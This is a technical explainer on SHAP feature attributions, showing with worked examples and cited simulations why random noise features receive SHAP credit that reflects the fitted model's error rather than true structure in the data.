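# Why SHAP attributions to noise features reflect what a model learned, not what is true of the data

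## What does SHAP compute, and what counts as a noise feature?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. If a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and a few dozen other measurements, SHAP calculates how much each measurement raised or lowered that patient's score relative to the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call it by far the most widely used explanation method in science, with applications in biology, medicine, geoscience, psychiatry and other fields.

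SHAP describes the model, although a scientist who uses it in this way usually wants to learn about patients or soils and trains the model for that purpose. A model fitted to a limited sample picks up some accidental patterns along with the real ones, so SHAP can assign a column of purely random numbers a sizable share of the credit for the model's predictions.

### The fitted model and the target function

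A feature is an input variable, such as age. The outcome, Y, is the quantity to predict. Training searches for a function that predicts Y well on rows of data that record both the features and Y. The resulting function is the fitted model, f̂.

The target function, f*, is the best prediction anyone could make from the same features:

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

f*(x) is the average outcome among all cases whose features take the values x, and no other function of those features has a lower expected squared error. Outside a simulation, f* is unknown. The fitted model is an estimate of f* from finite data, and in practice the two differ.

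The formula of a simple enough model shows each feature's role, such as its coefficient in a linear model. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles and deep networks perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from the parameters. An attribution method instead assigns each feature a number, called its attribution, for a given prediction.

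### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for splitting what a group of players earns together. The game has d players and a rule v(S) that gives the earnings of every possible group S. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Suppose Ann alone would earn the company 10, Bob alone 20, and the two together 50. If Ann arrives first, she adds 10 and Bob then adds 40. If Bob arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 30. Ann's average contribution over the two orders is 20 and Bob's is 30, which add up to 50.

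The Shapley value does the same for any number of players: it is a player's average contribution over all d! orders in which the players could join. Many of those orders put the same players ahead of player i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without player i, including the empty group. The right-hand bracket is how much i adds by joining S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since the players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

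Game theorists favour this division because it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the earnings of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are the shares.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. The main addition is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, that feature's attribution must not fall.

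### How SHAP turns a prediction into a game

In SHAP, the players are the features, and the earnings are the model's prediction for the case being explained. Defining v(S) is difficult for an incomplete group because a model trained on 79 features cannot run on only five of them. Something has to stand in for the missing 74. The value function is the rule that determines what counts as the model's prediction when only some features are known.

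Both common value functions average the model's output over many values of the missing features. Those values come from background data, usually a sample of training or test rows.

Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f̂(x_S, X_R)]

Here x_S holds the known values and X_R stands for the remaining features, drawn from the background data. To find the value of "age alone" for a 70-year-old patient, we set age to 70 in every background row, leave the other measurements as they are, run the model on each row and average the outputs.

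Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[f̂(X) | X_S = x_S]

If the known feature is a high body weight, conditional SHAP fills in only body mass index values that occur with such a weight. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with this conditional average but proposed the marginal one as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the marginal version is now more widely used. The two versions agree when all features are independent but can differ when features are correlated.

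The choice of background data also matters, because SHAP compares each prediction against it. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives an example of a linear model with a single row of zeros as the background. The gender feature's attribution for a given man is 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions. Using the average row as the background removes this discrepancy.

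### An example by hand

Take a fitted model with two features,

f̂(x, z) = 0.5x + 0.1z,

where both features have mean 0 in the background data, and explain its prediction at x = 2 and z = −1. The prediction is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Under marginal SHAP the four values of the game are:

- with neither feature known, the average prediction, 0;
- with only x known, 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.0;
- with only z known, 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1;
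- with both known, 0.9.

Two features can join in two orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to x | Credit to z |
|---|---|---|
| x, then z | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 |
| z, then x | 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0 | −0.1 − 0 = −0.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The attributions are therefore 1.0 for x and −0.1 for z. In a linear model the order never matters, and the attribution of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for marginal SHAP. A feature whose value equals its mean gets an attribution of zero, however large its coefficient.

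For other kinds of model, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, because the formula uses every subset of them, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Most software therefore samples the subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes the values exactly in reasonable time for models built from decision trees. Noise features can receive credit even in exact values, which have no sampling error.

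### Properties of the attributions

The four axioms hold for the game v. They do not necessarily hold for the model, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) stress in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, because the game also depends on how the value function is defined from the model. Under marginal SHAP, three useful properties carry over to the model.

The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction:

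φ₁ + … + φ_d = f̂(x) − E[f̂(X)]

In the example, the attributions sum to the difference between two model outputs, 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0, as they always do. The calculation doesn't use the true outcome for the case, so even a badly wrong prediction gets a complete set of attributions.

The attributions are also linear in the model. If a model is the sum of two functions, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two functions. The value function is linear in the model, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This carries over to the attributions because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these averages with fixed weights. In the example, z's attribution comes entirely from the model's 0.1z term.

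Finally, marginal SHAP gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. If changing z never changes the output of f̂, then adding z to any group of known features changes nothing, so every term in the formula is zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP largely on this ground. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish those inputs from the real-world properties they record. Conditional SHAP can give an ignored feature a nonzero value if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

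### From one prediction to a ranking of features

To find out which features matter overall, users usually compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of its attributions over a dataset, ignoring sign.

mean absolute SHAP of feature i = E[ |φᵢ(X)| ]

Without the absolute value, positive and negative attributions would cancel. In the example model, z's attributions average exactly zero, even though z shifts almost every prediction. If x and z are both normally distributed with variance 1, their mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.40 and 0.08, so z accounts for one sixth of the total.

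Lundberg and colleagues present such a ranking as a bar chart for a model that predicts mortality from 79 features in 14,407 Americans. They warn that a single average can hide rare but large effects, so a blood test that strongly affects the prediction for a few people may rank low. Because the score averages the sizes of contributions and ignores their signs, it can never be negative, and a feature's small, erratic contributions add up instead of cancelling out. The score is in the units of the prediction, such as dollars or log odds, and contains no information about accuracy.

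A function can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed an example with two features and data lying on a ring, where this happens to one of the features. Marginal SHAP combines feature values that never occur together, and the function's behaviour at those artificial points can hide the dependence. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. They deliberately searched for the function using a linear program, so the example shows that the problem is possible but is little evidence of how often it affects ordinary models.

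### Noise features

A noise feature is independent of the outcome and all the other features taken together. The standard example is a column of random numbers added to a spreadsheet. Knowing its value does not change the expected outcome, whatever the values of the other features, so the target function does not depend on it and a correct predictor does not have to use it.

The words "taken together" are necessary. Let x and z be two fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Then z is independent of Y and of x, but x and z together determine Y, so z is not a noise feature. A suppressor variable is not a noise feature either. It is unrelated to the outcome on its own but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

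The definition of a noise feature refers only to the data, not to any model. By contrast, Chen and colleagues (2020) use "irrelevant features" to mean features that the model does not use. In the example model, z is relevant in their sense because its coefficient is 0.1. Whether z is a noise feature depends on the target function. If f*(x, z) = 0.5x and z is independent of everything else, then z is a noise feature that the fitted model has learned to use. If f*(x, z) = 0.5x + 0.1z, then z is not a noise feature and the model is exactly right. The attribution to z at z = −1 is −0.1 in both cases, because the calculation does not use Y.

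### Faithfulness and predictive usefulness

Whether −0.1 is the right answer depends on what the attribution is for. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the fitted model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they name the original SHAP paper among the works that conflate the two. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because an explanation method has to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), likewise separates faithfulness from giving the true reasons for an answer, which do not depend on any model.

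By this standard, the −0.1 is faithful even when z is pure noise, because the model contains the term 0.1z and an attribution of zero would misdescribe it. This can be checked directly in a two-term formula, but checking it in a large model is much harder. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

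*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) gives an example from simulated data, where the noise features are known. For a case near the median prediction, a noise feature received a larger SHAP contribution than one of the genuine features. The paper describes this as a likely sign that the model was over-emphasising the noise feature in that region, which is a conclusion about the model.

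A feature's predictive usefulness is how much it lowers prediction error on held-out data, which is data not used to fit the model. Measuring it requires knowing the outcomes for that data. A noise feature has no predictive usefulness, and relying on one makes a model's predictions for new cases worse on average.

Whether a model uses a feature is a separate question from whether the feature helps to predict the outcome, and ordinary SHAP values address the first. The two answers can diverge over time, as they did for a hospital model studied by Lundberg and colleagues. They trained the model on one year of records to predict the length of surgical procedures from 2,185 features, then followed it over the next three years. To track whether features were still helping, they applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, which brings the true outcome into the calculation. At first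 the feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, reduced the error. Later the model still used the feature as it had learned to, but the feature increased the error because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for that condition took.

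## Why does SHAP give credit to a feature that predicts nothing?

An ordinary SHAP calculation uses only the fitted model f̂, the case to explain and the background data. Sundararajan and Najmi list the inputs of each variant they study, and none includes the outcome Y. The outcomes affect a SHAP value only through their use in fitting f̂.

The example model f̂(x, z) = 0.5x + 0.1z is therefore compatible with two worlds. In world A the target function is 0.5x and z is noise, and in world B the target function is 0.5x + 0.1z. If x and z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 in both worlds, SHAP receives the same inputs in each and produces the same attributions, averages and rankings. An exact algorithm or a larger background sample only brings the results closer to the same values. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish the worlds either, because the only extra information it uses is the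 joint distribution of the features, which is the same in both.

We could tell the two worlds apart by measuring the model's error on new outcomes. With enough new rows, deleting the term 0.1z lowers the error in world A and raises it in world B.

Whether a feature improves a single prediction also depends on the outcome. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, points out that performance measures include the true outcome, so a feature's contribution to performance will usually differ from its SHAP value. Suppose a short credit history raises a borrower's predicted risk of default by five percentage points. This makes the prediction more accurate if the borrower defaults and less accurate if the borrower repays, but the SHAP value is +5 either way.

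### The attribution of a model's error

Any fitted model is the target function plus an error:

f̂ = f* + (f̂ − f*)

SHAP values are linear in the function they explain. For any feature i, any case and a fixed background, it follows that

φᵢ(f̂) = φᵢ(f*) + φᵢ(f̂ − f*)

This applies to the values that common software produces. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, exact Shapley values are linear by construction, and so are the values from TreeSHAP, the exact algorithm for tree models. KernelSHAP samples subsets of features, and its values become linear as the number of samples approaches infinity.

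The term φᵢ(f*) is what a scientist would usually like to have. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, call it the model-agnostic version of SHAP, since it explains the process that generated the data, and they contrast it with the model-specific version, φᵢ(f̂). They note that it is zero everywhere for a feature that is irrelevant to E[Y | X], by the dummy axiom. A noise feature z is such a feature, so

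φ_z(f̂) = φ_z(f̂ − f*)

SHAP's entire attribution to a noise feature comes from the model's error. In world A, that error is 0.1z, so at z = −1 both the error and z's attribution are −0.1.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated 20 independent features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. They then fitted a model with the default settings of xgboost, a library for boosted decision trees. The target function was a constant, which has SHAP values of zero, so every nonzero attribution came from the model's error. The model overfitted the small training set, and SHAP showed that it relied on a number of the features, but shuffling the features' values in test data revealed none that helped it predict. Molnar and colleagues recommend SHAP for finding out which features a model relies on, whether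 or not these help it generalise.

Attributions to real features also contain error. If the model's coefficient for x is 0.6 when the true one is 0.5, a sixth of x's attribution is error. For a noise feature, we know the true coefficient is zero, so all of its attribution is error.

A noise feature can also distort the attribution of a real one. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved. If the model's error is 0.1xz instead of 0.1z, then at x = 2 and z = −1 the error is −0.2, and x and z each receive −0.1. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports distortion of this general kind in neural networks for biological data, where many noise features could disturb the ranking of features that strongly predicted the outcome without them. Its speculative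 explanation is that deep networks are very good at finding any combination of features that reduces training error, including combinations of a noise feature with a real one.

The identity holds for conditional SHAP too, as long as every function is explained with the same features. Sundararajan and Najmi present an example in which linearity seems to fail because the features differ. They explain the function y² using only y, which gives y an attribution of 22.5, and the function x using only x, which gives y nothing. They then explain the sum using both features, which gives y 13.25. When both features are used throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The target function's contribution to a noise feature z is again zero, because knowing z does not change the expected value of f*.

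### How least squares learns a noise feature

World A shows where the error comes from. Let each outcome be 0.5x plus random variation ε with variance 1, and fit a linear model with x and z to 100 rows by least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error on those rows. Since x and z are nearly uncorrelated in the sample, the coefficient of z is approximately

b = Σ zε / Σ z²

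The numerator is a sum of 100 products of unrelated numbers. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has a standard deviation of 10. The denominator is about 100, so the standard error of b, which is how much b typically varies from one sample to another, is about 10/100 = 0.1.

This is where the 0.1 in the example model comes from. About a third of samples would give z a coefficient at least that large, positive or negative, and the coefficient would be exactly zero only if the 100 products summed to zero.

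Least squares gives z a nonzero coefficient because that improves the fit to the training rows. A coefficient of b lowers the mean squared error on those rows by about b², here 0.01. The accidental pattern is absent from new data, so the same coefficient raises the error there by b².

Changing the units of z doesn't change its SHAP values. If the new units make z ten times as spread out, its coefficient becomes ten times smaller, so the product of spread and coefficient, on which the SHAP values depend, stays the same.

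Over many training samples, b averages zero, since it is as often negative as positive. Mean absolute SHAP ignores the sign, so its average in this setting is (2/π) × 0.1, or about 0.064, although its value for the target function is 0. Training on more data reduces this bias, but repeating the study and averaging the scores does not. Whitehouse and colleagues analyze the general problem. If we insert a fitted model into the formula for mean absolute or mean squared SHAP, the model's error biases the estimate too much for standard confidence intervals to be valid, unless the model approaches f* faster than is normally possible.

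### Fifty noise features

With 1,000 rows, one real feature with coefficient 0.5, and 50 noise features, all independent with variance 1, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.0325. This is slightly more than 1/√1000 because the model estimates 52 quantities from the same rows. A noise feature's mean absolute SHAP value is about (2/π) × 0.0325 = 0.021 on average. The real feature's is about 0.40, roughly 19 times as much, so the ranking clearly separates it from the noise features.

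Together, however, the 50 noise features' mean absolute SHAP values add up to about 1.03, or 72% of the total for all features in the model.

That percentage greatly overstates the noise features' effect on the predictions. In any one row, some of them push the prediction up and others push it down, and most of these contributions cancel out. If we add up the 50 attributions in each row before taking the absolute value, the average is only about 0.18.

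Squared coefficients better measure the noise features' combined contribution, because the variances of independent contributions add. They sum to about 0.053 for the noise features, compared with 0.25 for the real feature. By this measure, the noise features account for 17% of the variation in the model's predictions.

The distinction affects how to read published figures. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added random features to existing datasets, up to ten for each original feature, and retrained the models. It then measured "signal mass", the fraction of total absolute SHAP that goes to the original features. In the 50-feature regression, signal mass would be 28%, even though the real feature produces 83% of the variation in the predictions. Signal mass can therefore overstate the influence of noise features, but this does not explain away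 differences between groups of cases within the same model, which are the paper's main comparison. Attribution shifted substantially towards the noise features in cases with high epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data). This fits the identity, since a model's error tends to be larger where it had little data to learn from.

Weak real features are harder to tell from noise. A feature with a true coefficient of 0.05 would have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.04 if the model estimated the coefficient perfectly. About six of the 50 noise features would typically exceed that, and the largest would reach about 0.065.

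### A larger attribution means more harm

For a noise feature that does not interact with the others, the variance of its SHAP values equals the error it adds on new data. Suppose that

f̂ = g(x) + h(z),

where x now stands for all the other features and z is noise. Whichever features are already known, adding z replaces the average of h, which we can call c, with h(z). Every term in the Shapley formula therefore contains the same difference, and

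φ_z = h(z) − c

Herren and Hahn give the same result for any feature without interactions. Its SHAP value is the model's expected prediction given that feature's value, minus the model's overall expected prediction.

To find the error that z adds, compare f̂ with the model g(x) + c, which is the same except that it holds z's term at its average. Let R = Y − g(x) − c be the second model's error on a new case. The error of f̂ is then R − φ_z, and its expected square is

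E[(R − φ_z)²] = E[R²] − 2E[Rφ_z] + E[φ_z²]

R depends only on the outcome and the other features, and z is independent of all of these, so E[Rφ_z] = E[R] × E[φ_z]. This is zero because φ_z has mean zero. The first term is the expected squared error without z, so z adds exactly E[φ_z²] to the error, which is both the mean square and the variance of its SHAP values.

In the example model, h(z) = 0.1z, so the added error is 0.1² = 0.01. The 50 noise features together add about 0.053 to an error that could not fall below 1. The proof requires z to have the same distribution in the background data and the new data, but it doesn't require g to be accurate.

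For a noise feature, a higher SHAP score means a worse model, although users normally read a high score as a sign that the feature is important. In world B, the same variance of 0.01 is how much z reduces the error.

Between these two cases there is a break-even point. If the true coefficient of z is β and the model has learned b, including z changes the expected squared error by

(β − b)² − β² = b² − 2bβ

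The feature improves predictions if its learned coefficient, b, has the right sign and is less than twice the true coefficient in size. A learned coefficient of 0.1 therefore makes predictions worse whenever the true one is below 0.05, even if the feature has a real effect.

When z interacts with another feature in the model, the variance of z's SHAP values no longer equals the expected squared error that z adds. If the model's error is 0.1xz, using z adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. SHAP assigns half of the interaction to x, so the SHAP values of z are 0.05xz and their variance is 0.0025, a quarter of the added error.

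### Sample size and regularisation

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of rows. With 100 times as much data, a noise feature's mean absolute SHAP falls to a tenth and the error it adds falls to a hundredth. More data helps less if the number of features grows with it. A regression with 500 noise features and 10,000 rows has about as much added error as one with 50 noise features and 1,000 rows, but the mean absolute SHAP values of its noise features sum to about 3.3 instead of 1.03. Decision trees don't follow such simple rules, because they search for the best split at each step, and a feature with many distinct values offers more splits that could look good by chance.

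Regularisation constrains a model during training so that it fits less noise. Two common forms for linear models penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. The two methods affect SHAP values very differently.

With uncorrelated features of equal variance, ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. A penalty that halves the real feature's coefficient also halves those of the noise features. All the SHAP values shrink, but their ranking and relative shares do not change, and no noise feature's coefficient reaches zero.

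The lasso instead moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets those smaller than this amount to zero. A noise feature whose coefficient is set to zero has a marginal SHAP value of zero for every input.

We can work out approximately what happens in the regression with 50 noise features if each penalty has the strength that minimises error on new data.

| Method | Mean absolute SHAP of the real feature | Noise features in use | Their summed mean absolute SHAP |
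|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.40 | 50 | 1.03 |
| Ridge | 0.33 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Lasso | 0.35 | about 4 | 0.04 |

The best ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient by about 18%, since a stronger one would shrink the real effect too much. The lasso does much better here because the example has one strong feature among many useless ones. Even so, the lasso penalty that gives the best predictions leaves about four noise features in the model. A stronger penalty would remove them but would also shrink the real coefficient further.

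A lasso model can also give zero weight to features that are not noise. When Sundararajan and Najmi fitted one to data on 442 diabetes patients, it used only three of the ten features, so the other seven got zero attribution under a version of SHAP with a single background row. Those seven may still be related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues observe in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, spreads the weight among them instead. The lasso also tends to drop real effects that are smaller than its threshold.

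Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training rows as closely as it can. Its effect depends on how the model learns. In a linear model, gradient descent starts all the coefficients at zero and adjusts them together in small steps. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, all the coefficients have moved the same fraction of the way to their least-squares values at any step, so stopping when they are halfway there has the same effect as a ridge penalty that halves them.

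At each step, componentwise boosting adjusts only the feature that most improves the fit. Molnar and colleagues describe it as having built-in feature selection. In the 50-feature example, it would adjust only the real feature until that feature's remaining effect fell to about 0.08, the size of the largest accidental effect. Stopping before that point keeps every noise feature at zero.

Limiting the size of a neural network is another way to restrain it, but this had mixed results in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*. Smaller layers made the attributions more stable when there were many noise features, but prediction accuracy became unstable.

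### Why held-out rows do not remove the attribution

A common precaution is to compute SHAP values on held-out data. Held-out data is essential for measuring error, and it seems natural that it would filter out learned noise too. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) warns that a feature can look important because the model has fit noise in its sample, and computes SHAP values out of sample to avoid this.

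SHAP still gives credit to the noise feature z on held-out rows because f̂ stays the same. The example model includes the term 0.1z for every row, including rows it wasn't trained on. If z has the same distribution in the held-out data, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.08 there as well. The held-out outcomes could show that the term is useless, but SHAP doesn't use them.

If a flexible model has memorised individual training rows, its predictions for those rows may be unusually extreme, and the attributions may be larger there than on new rows. But z will generally receive credit on new rows too, as long as the model's output varies with z among them.

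Agyekum and Obese's results do not show a filtering effect. They forecast US inflation three months ahead from nine features, using random forests, which average many decision trees. In the version that uses only data available at the time, the mean absolute SHAP value was higher out of sample than in sample for six features, lower for two and unchanged for one. The value for unemployment rose from 0.025 in sample to 0.107 out of sample, while the value for payroll growth fell from 0.655 to 0.332.

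These differences don't isolate the effect of new rows, because the models also differ. The in-sample values come from one forest fitted to the whole period, while the out-of-sample values come from a series of forests refitted every month, starting with as few as 60 months of data. Models fitted to so little data probably learn more noise, which alone would raise the out-of-sample values.

Held-out rows do help once the calculation includes their outcomes. *LLpowershap* (2024), a feature-selection method, includes them by applying SHAP to the model's error, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the hospital model. Noise features then received lower values on test data than on training data. *LLpowershap* also notes that SHAP software for tree models sometimes gives noise features nonzero values, so zero is an unreliable cut-off for identifying informative features.

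## How much credit do noise features get in experiments?

The clearest cases of noise features with large attributions come from random forests, because of how decision trees grow.

### Why trees pick up noise

A decision tree divides its training rows with one yes/no test at a time, such as whether a passenger is younger than ten. At each node, a group of rows still to be divided, the algorithm tries many tests and keeps the one that most reduces impurity, the variation in outcomes within groups. It repeats the search in each new group until the groups are too small or too uniform to divide. These final groups are called leaves, and the tree predicts the average outcome in the leaf where a case ends up.

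This search includes noise features, and the more distinct values a noise feature has, the more chances it has of being chosen. In a node with 120 rows, a continuous feature has up to 119 possible cut points, while a two-valued feature has one. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason importance scores for trees favour features with many values.

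Lucky splits are easiest to find in small nodes. Suppose a node holds four passengers, two who survived and two who died. If each has a different random ID number, some cut point separates the survivors from the dead perfectly one time in three. A random two-valued feature does so one time in eight. In a node of 100 passengers, neither feature has a realistic chance of a perfect split.

A tree can also split on a two-valued feature only once along any path, because the rows on each side of the split then all have the same value for that feature. In a simulation in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), only one of five features affected the outcome. It had two values, and the forest split on it least often.

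A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the training rows. The sampled rows are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag. At each node, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. Averaging the trees cancels some of the accidental patterns they learn, but not all, because their samples overlap.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, worked out how much a tree's size matters. They studied impurity importance, the default score in most random forest software, which adds up the reductions in impurity from all the splits on a feature. If every feature is noise and the tree grows until each leaf is uniform, the noise features' scores add up to the entire variance of the outcome, because the tree has reproduced every training outcome. For trees in general, the expected total for the noise features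 is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where n is the number of rows, p the number of features, d the maximum depth, m the smallest leaf allowed and C a constant. Raising the smallest leaf from 1 row to 100 divides this bound by at least 100. The number of features matters much less. With 1,000 rows, going from 50 features to 500 raises the bound by about a fifth.

The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of each other and of the real ones, and it covers only impurity importance. The paper has no equivalent theorem for SHAP, although SHAP rankings also improved with larger leaves in its experiments.

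### Loecher's simulations and the Titanic

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) tested SHAP on simulated data with 120 rows, a yes/no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories.

In the null case, none of the five features was related to the outcome, yet SHAP scores were much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories, as were impurity importance scores. A score that reflected the data would have been similar for all five.

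In the second case, only the two-valued feature affected the outcome, which was "yes" with probability 35% for one of its values and 65% for the other. That difference is large enough that a standard comparison of two groups of 60 rows would detect it in more than nine samples out of ten. Yet impurity importance gave the real feature the lowest average score of the five. SHAP separated it from the noise features moderately well, but still inflated the scores of those with many values. The published version of this work, *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023), repeated both simulations 100 times with forests of 400 trees and found the same bias, less severe for SHAP than for impurity importance.

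One likely reason for the difference is that the effects of lucky splits can cancel in SHAP values but not in impurity importance. A split never increases impurity in the training rows, so every lucky split raises a feature's impurity importance. A forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' SHAP values, so when lucky splits in different trees push the same prediction in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel before the absolute value is taken.

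Loecher also fitted a forest to the passenger list of the Titanic, predicting survival from age, sex, ticket class and passengerID, an arbitrary number unique to each passenger. PassengerID received a large SHAP score. For the passenger with ID 42, it made the second-largest contribution to the prediction, while ticket class ranked fourth, far behind. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled, correctly showed no sign that the ID mattered.

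Noise features aren't labeled in real data, so Loecher shuffled the IDs among the passengers, which made the ID noise by construction, and fitted the forest again. The spread of the ID's SHAP values barely changed. This is good evidence that the forest had found little or nothing real in the original IDs, though the check could have missed a very slight pattern. Computing the SHAP values on only the out-of-bag rows reduced the ID's share but did not remove it.

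### Telling five real features from 45 noise features

Li and colleagues designed a larger test, which Loecher, and later Zhu and colleagues, reused. It has 50 independent features: the first has two possible values, the second has three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features, chosen at random, affect a yes/no outcome, and the remaining 45 features are noise.

The test takes every pair of one real feature and one noise feature, and measures how often an importance score ranks the real one higher. This fraction is the AUC (area under the curve). A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

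Loecher's 2020 paper used 1,000 rows and forests of 100 deep trees, with leaves as small as one row, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

| Importance score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| SHAP, in-bag rows only | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all rows | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows only | 0.73 |

The impurity score ranks the features in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design is the hardest case for this score, since the real features are all among those with the fewest values. SHAP does much better, but it still ranks the noise feature above the real one in about a third of the pairs.

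Each real feature has a small effect. Moving one from its lowest value to its highest raises the probability of a "yes" from about 45% to 55%. But weak effects alone do not explain SHAP's score. By calculation, ranking the 50 features by their plain correlation with the outcome would give an AUC of about 0.89 with 1,000 rows. The data therefore contain enough information to sort most of the features correctly, but much of that information is missing from the forest's SHAP ranking.

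The in-bag figure is the lowest of the three for SHAP because a tree with one-row leaves fits its in-bag outcomes exactly, so its accidental patterns are strongest on those rows. Leaving those rows out of the SHAP calculation improves the ranking, although the forest stays the same.

Permutation importance does no better than SHAP here, although it got passengerID right. Li and colleagues suggest that it did poorly in their own runs because the forest predicts so badly that shuffling a real feature reduces accuracy hardly more than shuffling a noise feature. A low AUC can therefore come from a score that is too imprecise for the task, as well as from a bias towards features with many values.

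Li and colleagues varied the leaf size directly. Besides the 50-feature design, they used real measurements of 80 biomolecules at 3,912 places in the fruit-fly genome. They chose five of the biomolecules as the real features and shuffled the values of each of the others to turn it into noise. They simulated both yes/no and numerical outcomes.

| Data and outcome | SHAP, leaves of 1 or more | SHAP, leaves of 100 or more | Impurity, leaves of 1 or more | Impurity, leaves of 100 or more |
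|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features, yes/no | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 50 features, numerical | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Genome, yes/no | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Genome, numerical | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Larger leaves helped SHAP in every row of the table, but much less than they helped impurity importance. SHAP's results varied more between rows of the table than with leaf size. For both numerical outcomes, random error had 100 times the variance of the real features' combined effect, but SHAP ranked noise above signal more often than not in the 50-feature data and almost always ranked signal above noise in the genome data. The genome data had nearly four times as many observations, and its real features were not systematically the ones with the fewest values, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

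SHAP's AUC of 0.55 in the first row is lower than the 0.66 in Loecher's version of the same test. Li and colleagues considered ten features at each node, while Loecher considered three. A many-valued noise feature is more often among ten candidates than among three, so it has more chances to score higher than a real feature, which may explain the gap.

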